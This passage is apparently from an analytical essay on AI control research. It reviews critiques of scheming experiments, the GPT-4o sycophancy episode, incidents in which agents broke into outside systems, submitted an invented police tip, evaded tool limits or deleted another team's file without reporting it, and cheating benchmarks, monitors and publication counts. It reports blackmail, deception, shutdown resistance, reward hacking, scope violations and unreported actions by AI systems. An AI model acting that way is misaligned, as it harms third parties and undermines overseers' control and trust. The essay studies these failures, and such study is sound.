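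Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no proper comparison, did not define what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence did not support. For example, a researcher suggested a hiring website to GPT-4 and operated the browser in the test behind the well-known story that the model decided to hire a human worker and lie to them to get past a CAPTCHA.

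In another study, models played chess against a very strong program and sometimes cheated by editing the positions of the pieces. The critics accepted the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried this in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking if they might be meant to confuse the opponent, and such moves may just be mistakes.

The critics were especially doubtful about invented stories. In an Anthropic experiment, a model playing a company's assistant discovered that an employee was having an affair, and sometimes used this to blackmail him. The researchers had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the experiment proved the model could write such a threat but showed little about how often it would do so in ordinary use. They made a similar point about models that receive conflicting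 instructions and sometimes resist being shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

One of the replies they discussed is that a single example is enough if the worst case would be a catastrophe. They answered that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and that one has to watch more points to find out. This is right if the question is how likely the behaviour is. But a single well-documented case can still refute the claim that models never do something, and that can be enough for a developer choosing what to test next.

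Another reply is that harm still matters when a model causes it by following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues thought this less worrying, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. But users often give careless or contradictory instructions, and an agent that handles them badly can do real damage whatever its motives.

The critics conceded more to the objection that AI improves much faster than apes do. They accepted that researchers should sometimes publish before making every possible comparison, since a study could otherwise be useless by the time it came out, but they still thought the field favoured speed too much. They also rejected the argument that the danger is great enough to justify accepting weaker evidence, because research that turns out to be wrong damages the whole field's credibility. Cotra had hoped that experiments on current models would win over other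 scientists, but the critics argued that bad experiments could put them off.

Some studies already met the critics' standards. Experiments have found that models may behave differently when they have reason to think people are observing them, and the critics praised one of these for changing only one detail between two otherwise identical conditions. They also recommended finding out which part of training produces a harmful behaviour. Anthropic later investigated this for the blackmail scenario, asking whether its training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from another part of training, or whether the safety training had left a gap. A contrived scenario can therefore help find a fault, even if it is a poor guide to how common the fault is.

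The critique applies most strongly to experiments built on a dramatic story, where the researchers write the temptation, leave the model one way out and then describe the result as the model's intention. It applies less to model organisms. The researchers gave the model in the auditing exercise its strange objective, so nobody needs to prove it had one, but that model is not evidence that such objectives arise naturally. The production training study compared models trained with and without particular remedies, which is the kind of control the critics wanted, but words like "sabotage" can still lead readers to assume a motive.

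These criticisms mostly don't apply to sandwiching, weak-to-strong training and the over-optimisation curves, because each has a baseline and a score that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what a model wants. They could still have a version of Nim's problem, in which the answer reaches the subject by a route the researchers didn't intend. Bowman and colleagues showed their participants the correct answers, and the pretraining data for the students in the weak-to-strong experiments may have included good answers. Terrace found the trainers' cues by reviewing the recordings. The best check on a control method is often to try it on a larger model with different data. Anthropic did this with a method that had worked well on small models, and it made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.

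## What deployed systems have shown about control problems

A product with millions of users can fail in ways that researchers didn't think to test in experiments. Observing deployed systems can therefore show that a problem is real, including one that researchers described years earlier. It usually can't show what caused the problem, because developers change many things at once and disclose only some of the changes. It also can't show how common a problem is where nobody has looked.

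### What people click on and what they want

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each person sees. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by liking or replying. Engagement is easy to measure and helps sell advertising, but it is only a proxy for what users want.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. They registered their plan in advance, which kept them from picking whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They compared the posts the algorithm selected with a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, and asked users about the posts. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in either feed, so the comparison was needed to tell whether the ranking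 increased their number.

The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected for them.

Suppose 1,000 people see an insulting political post and a calm one. If 80 reply to the insulting post and 30 reply to the calm one, a ranking based on replies puts the insulting post first, even if 600 people would rather have seen the calm one. Christiano pointed out that a system that infers people's wishes from their behaviour needs a good model of their mistakes. A ranking based on replies has no such model, so it can't distinguish a reply that someone enjoyed writing from one they regret.

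Whether this is a failure of control depends on whose wishes count. Twitter's engineers built a system to increase engagement, and if it did, it served the company's purpose. Raji and Dobbe made a similar point about Netflix, whose interests conflicted with those of its customers. The audit is still good evidence that optimizing a proxy can give users something other than what they say they want, even in a system much less capable than the ones Christiano worried about. It measured what the ranking showed people and how they responded, but not whether months of such posts changed anyone's politics.

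Milli and colleagues also considered ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2025, when it began training ChatGPT on user ratings.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

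OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For an update, the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

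OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several changes to a model's training can together encourage flattery even if each one tests well on its own. Suppose the main training signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.30, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 with any one of the changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 with all three.

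The tests of the combined model did not catch the problem either. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

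By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's message. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on what people liked at the time. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

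Control researchers had warned about this kind of failure for years. Christiano's party planner is the closest example from those warnings, since a thumbs-up is almost literally a reward button. Anthropic had compared models that satisfy the letter of their training to scientists who publish many poor papers because their careers depend on how many they publish. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which includes giving answers that exploit quirks in the people judging them.

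GPT-4o's behavior confirmed only the milder part of these warnings. Training on people's approval made the model more agreeable, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that it planned to win approval or understood its users well enough to manipulate them systematically. The flattery was also obvious enough for the company to notice within days. Christiano was more worried about a system whose users can't tell that an answer is bad, in which case neither the thumbs-down button nor the expert testers would help much.

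OpenAI's account of the cause is also tentative. It said the changes "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To find out what each change contributed, the company could train a version of the model with every combination of changes. That would take eight models for three changes and 1,024 for ten. A company in a hurry to fix its product has little reason to do this, so researchers may have to find the cause with smaller models.

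### Agents on other people's websites

OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in about a day, but an agent can affect people who never chose to use it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web-fetching tool.

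*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and the database to a state agency. The form was for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a tip it had invented. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House, and said the real-world effects had been minimal.

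None of these cases happened while Claude was working for customers, so we can't tell from them how often it does such things in ordinary use. But the websites were real, and their operators had not agreed to take part in a test.

The false tip is close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by a side effect in 2016, because the police had to deal with something outside Claude's task. The workarounds are closer to reward hacking. The cases also raise the problem of safe exploration again. Coding agents can practise on copies of software, but nobody has a copy of the whole web. In some tests, Anthropic had deliberately given Claude internet access to grade it on realistic tasks.

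More serious incidents had come to light that summer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The Qwen Team's coding model had done something similar when it downloaded other people's fixes, but those fixes were public, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

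Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

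These incidents all involve an agent doing something unwanted on the internet, but their causes differ. In the four cases that Anthropic investigated, a model could have attacked a real system because it relied on instructions that described a simulation. Correcting the configuration would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop an agent from working around a fee on a website it has correctly identified as real. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

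It is even harder to say how common such behaviour is. Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. That range applies only to one model attempting one kind of task, with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents because it left out a group of records. It covered about 141,000 records of evaluations and found the other three. The company came across the fourth only when it was collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

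That is reassuring about serious incidents in those records if Claude is good at recognising them. Anthropic's October account concerned milder behaviour, which the company started looking for only after it had searched for severe cases. The account did not include the number of incidents or the number of records searched, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

### How often agents cheat

A standard test makes it easier to compare models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

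Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

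Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table shows the results for eight of them and the chance that each would cheat at least once in ten tasks, assuming every task carries the same independent risk. For a cheating rate *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | At least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 10% |
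| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | over 99% |

The last column probably overstates the risk in everyday work, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat, and many real tasks offer no such opportunity. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. A model would score 8% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The first pattern would suggest a more general tendency to cheat, whereas in the second a developer could probably find and fix two specific faults.

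Some leading models cheat in about 1% of runs and others in more than half. Such a large difference would be surprising if cheating were an unavoidable result of training capable agents with reinforcement learning. Something developers do seems to matter a great deal, but the test can't show what it is. It also can't rule out that some models behave better because they recognise tests more easily.

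Researchers also disagree on what to count, as the deleted file shows. Gray Swan treats the deletion as reward hacking, but in 2016 terminology it looks more like a side effect. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to look for such actions and treats its results as lower bounds because the model can miss some.

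Measured results also depend on how carefully someone checks the runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The average success rate was 41.5%, but fell to 26.1% when cheated runs didn't count as successes.

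The US standards agency, NIST, had previously found cheating in only 0.3% of the records from a set of cybersecurity tasks. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure is a share of all runs, while 37.1% is a share of the successful ones. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's result is 0.371 × 0.415, or about 15%, still around 50 times as high. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't a measure of how much cheating NIST missed. NIST had warned that its figures reflected what its tool had detected in older data, and should not be taken as an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

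Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without any. Telling a model not to cheat is therefore likely to reduce cheating, but can't be relied on to prevent it.

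*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints that users have posted about AI agents, and its totals are based on 3,607 of them. A language model sorted the complaints, often into more than one category. About 43% involved agents that did more than the user wanted, 17% involved destructive actions such as deleting something, and only 6% involved reward hacking. Most of the reported harm was negligible or minor, and the model rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe.

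These reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post them. Nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are probably a poor guide even to which failures are most common, because a programmer will notice if an agent deletes a folder but may never find out that it weakened a test to make its code pass. The reports do show that users of these products now commonly complain about unwanted side effects, which were hard to find outside a game in 2017.

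### What developers changed afterwards

The academics who audited Twitter suggested an alternative ranking, but only the company could change what its users saw. OpenAI controlled both the research and the product, yet still failed to act in time on what its researchers knew. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that research had become part of the process for approving updates. OpenAI's Model Spec also discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for whether the model complied.

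OpenAI's first fixes did not need any research on control. It made a quick change to the system prompt and restored an earlier version of the model, which any software company might do with a faulty product. The longer-term changes drew more on what researchers already knew. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even if the evidence was hard to quantify and trials with users looked good. It had previously used its tests of deception mostly to track progress.

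The company acted in line with that promise in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Tests found the problem before customers did, which had not happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on deception. The new model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but outsiders can't run that test on the shelved model, so they can't tell how much the delay achieved.

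The break-in at Hugging Face also gave OpenAI a reason to be stricter, and it paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its systems, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back one large training run until 28 August. Isolation and network controls are standard computer security, which OpenAI tightened after an accident. The alignment tests draw more on control research, and OpenAI began requiring models like GPT-6 Astra to pass one before its own staff could use them.

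Overseers now also depend on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra included reading this reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in November that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, so ordinary progress in AI can remove the visible reasoning that this kind of monitoring relies on.

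Anthropic responded to its incidents with new tools and simple restrictions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over records of its recent tests and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

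In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all of its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its newer monitoring tools worked reliably. Anthropic said these tools had blocked every case in its report. Blocking known cases is a useful minimum, but a harder test would be whether the tools catch behaviour nobody has seen before. The UK AI Security Institute also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

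The developers improvised these restrictions, which was sensible because they had to stop the behaviour before they understood it. Anthropic's inoculation prompting is still the clearest case of a remedy that came directly from an experiment. Turning off internet access is much easier, but it only works inside the company because many customers want agents that can use the web.

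## What publication counts and surveys show about the field's progress and credibility

Christiano and others hoped that work on existing systems would help research on AI control grow and earn other scientists' respect. Publication counts can measure this growth, and surveys can show what AI researchers think of the problem. Most of these counts and surveys use the broader term "AI safety", and their results depend heavily on what people include in it.

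### How much AI research is about safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University, counts AI safety research very broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety released from 2018 to 2023, with the yearly number roughly quadrupling. But AI research as a whole grew too, so safety still made up only about 2% of it. An earlier ETO count, *The state of global AI safety research*, also found a 2% share for 2017 to 2022.

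ETO's newer data run to 2024 and allow a rough update. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with authors at American organisations, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles and roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%. This suggests a small rise but doesn't prove one, because ETO rounded the inputs.

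ETO defines safety research as work that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on bias, explainability and noisy data as well as alignment, so an article about recognising blurry road signs counts as much as one about overseeing a superhuman system. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field have criticised this broader use of the term and others have praised it.

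Even so, the definition leaves out most research on privacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include. It also leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably wouldn't count. Staff at Georgetown labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO trained a classifier to apply the definition to the rest. ETO calls the results estimates.

A count posted on LessWrong in 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a narrower definition and a much more selective set of papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 by title and abstract, with fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories from safety. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026. The 2026 figures cover only two of the conferences because the third had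 not yet taken place. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

Studies that select papers differently get different results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses keywords and a language model to find papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences.

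| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | All AI articles in English | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | 102,329 at twelve conferences | 3,483, including 609 that were also about ethics | 3.4% |
| LessWrong count, 2019–2026 | 55,794 at three conferences | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–2025 | 9,439 on generative AI | 1,178 | 12% |

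The LessWrong count defines safety more narrowly than ETO's but gives a larger share, 12% compared with 2%, because it covers leading conferences, where researchers who work on language models are common. They are rare among the two million articles in ETO's count, which deal with everything from cancer scans to factory robots. A reader who wants to know whether safety is a neglected subject could honestly quote either figure.

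The rise at the three conferences is harder to dismiss, because the definition and the conferences stayed the same. The language model labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety research, so it can't have wrongly given that label to more than 0.3% of that year's papers. Its error rate may have risen since, because more papers now mention safety in passing. But nearly all of the 999 papers it labelled as safety research in 2026 would have to be errors for there to have been no rise.

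### What the papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mostly peer-reviewed research to see which risks it addressed. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight types of risk.

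The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour such as an agent tampering with its own reward, included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that makes aircraft and medicines safe. They worried that presenting the field mainly as a defence against extinction would put off researchers who could contribute.

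This result fits the hope that control research could share problems with ordinary machine learning, but it is partly due to how the review searched for papers. "Robust" is the usual word for a method that copes with noise, so a search for it will find many papers about noise. The review also left out internet forums and most preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), where much of the research on advanced AI first appears.

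Critics often describe the field quite differently. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that it has put existential and speculative risks ahead of immediate harms that fall unequally on different people, citing a 2024 study of the field's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the critics mean a community that calls its work AI safety, while the review also covered engineers who may never have considered themselves part of that community.

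The LessWrong count falls between these two accounts. Interpretability was the largest area with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with 286. Scalable oversight had 164 papers, while scheming and deception had only 34 and agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI favoured, had 27. At these conferences at least, most safety research now uses models that people can train and test, as Christiano recommended.

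Conference papers may exaggerate this, because reviewers like experiments with measurable results. They also leave out much of the research done at companies, which can publish on their own websites without waiting for reviewers. The count included only five papers on model organisms, which are deliberately faulty models, although Anthropic's experiments with them have been some of the most widely discussed work in the field.

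Strauss and colleagues included research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model sort the safety papers into categories, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The companies' work was mostly about alignment and testing before release, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

To see how often researchers studied problems that arise in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other subjects. They found such words in about 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, or 4%. The universities had about 217 out of 3,578, or 6%. Only six company papers in more than five years matched the search for sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking. (These totals all adjust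 for shared authorship.)

Strauss and colleagues attributed this partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. They also blamed a tradition that sees the model itself as the source of danger and pays less attention to how people use it. The universities' 6% makes the commercial explanation less convincing on its own, because universities don't sell chatbots yet neglected the same subjects almost as much. Universities do face a different obstacle, since companies hold most of the records of how people use AI.

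The 4% probably understates what companies know. The search missed papers that used other terms, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that developers publish on the testing of particular models. Their data also stop in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy before that release, so the company's published papers were a poor guide to what its researchers were considering. But outsiders can't check or build on research that a company doesn't publish.

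### Who works with whom

People who study bias and other present harms of AI usually call their field AI ethics. They have studied deployed systems for years, so they would be obvious partners for control researchers who want to learn from practice. Roytburg and Miller examined how often the two groups write papers together. They drew a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in their collection, linking any two who had coauthored a paper.

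They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, compared with the roughly 50% expected if researchers in groups of these sizes had chosen partners at random. The safety researchers kept to their own group in 73.5% of their collaborations and the ethics researchers in 68.2%. Both figures are lower than 83.1% because a collaboration between the groups is included in each group's total but counted only once overall. For every 100 such collaborations, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a group.

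That sum also has a weakness, because it allows for only two groups. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of these researchers as having a mixed record, with papers that matched keywords from both fields. The calculation must either leave them out or assign each to one side, and both choices make the divide look cleaner than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the fields as fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most networks of scientists have a few people with many coauthors, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

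A better measure of separation is the share of pairs of researchers from opposite sides who are linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but not enormous gap.

The two fields overlap more in topics than in coauthors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analyses 3,555 papers from both and finds shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Coauthorship also doesn't capture how researchers read and use each other's work. Still, Raji and Dobbe's complaint that safety research overlooked people and institutions would be easier to answer if more safety researchers worked with people who study these subjects.

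### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A field can publish many papers without making progress, so researchers need to know whether their measurements are valid. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a developer could train a larger model, get a better score and advertise the improvement as safety work, a practice they called safetywashing.

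Their test begins with a table of scores for many models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then gave each model a single capability score, a weighted sum of its results:

capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a rescaled benchmark result and each *w* is a weight. Principal component analysis, a standard method, chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine, one number can capture most of the differences between them. For the 26 chat models in the study, this number captured about 71% of the variation.

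Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety ranks of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two models are off by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

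In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
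| MT-Bench | Answering well in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning people's votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. By that standard, several of the safety benchmarks were also capability benchmarks. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tended to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. Ren and colleagues warned against relying on this distinction without measuring, because they had found the results hard to predict.

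Their criticism applies directly to some control research. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure roughly what RLHF trains models to do, which is to give answers people prefer. QuALITY supplied the timed reading questions for the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. If a laboratory reported a higher QuALITY score as progress in scalable oversight, the criticism would be fair.

But a benchmark whose scores correlate with capability across models can still measure the effect of a safety method on one model. Ren and colleagues give a good example involving calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

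A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a score of 0.24, which is worse. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. This is why the Brier score had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy across models.

Now suppose the weaker model had been 90% confident while still right only 60% of the time. It would have scored 0.33. Training it to be less confident would improve its score to 0.24, entirely through better calibration. The measure is therefore misleading for comparing two companies' models, but useful for testing a method on a single model.

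Human preferences also tend to favour more capable models, but OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to a much larger version of GPT-3, so training had clearly changed something that greater size had not. Bowman and colleagues likewise judged oversight by how much the model helped people rather than by the model's own reading comprehension score.

The correlation also can't show why safety and capability rise together. Companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, which would raise both scores even if capability did nothing for safety. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4, which Ren and colleagues used as the upper limit for "low", would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Many of the models were also closely related, which makes the estimates even less certain.

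A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues made this point too. They recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation, and that companies avoid using highly correlated benchmarks to measure safety.

Later work has partly followed the direction they wanted. Gray Swan's test measures how often agents cheat, which is behaviour rather than knowledge, but someone would still have to calculate how closely its results follow capability. Roytburg and Miller proposed shared benchmarks that would require a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly. This would make it harder to score well on one by sacrificing the other, but larger models might still do better at both.

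The 2024 correlations are also partly out of date. They came from models such as Llama 3, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reported in 2026 that newer models had become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable. However, the 2024 result for sycophancy was a useful warning. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model for doing so.

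### What AI researchers think of the problem

AI researchers have become more supportive of safety research since the mid-2010s. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 49% of those who answered a survey question about AI safety research in 2016 wanted society to prioritize it more, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people were in the 2016 sample, but a rise of 21 percentage points is still too large to be due to chance.

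Most of the change seems to have happened before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reported 68% support in a 2019 survey, which 524 of the 2,652 invited researchers took. The survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few people who want AI to work would object to that, so the wording may have increased agreement.

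Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition of safety research, counting only work aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond whatever researchers achieve by making AI more capable. This excludes the kind of progress that Ren and colleagues would call safetywashing, and 70% of respondents still wanted more safety research. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited, but only 1,329 answered this question.

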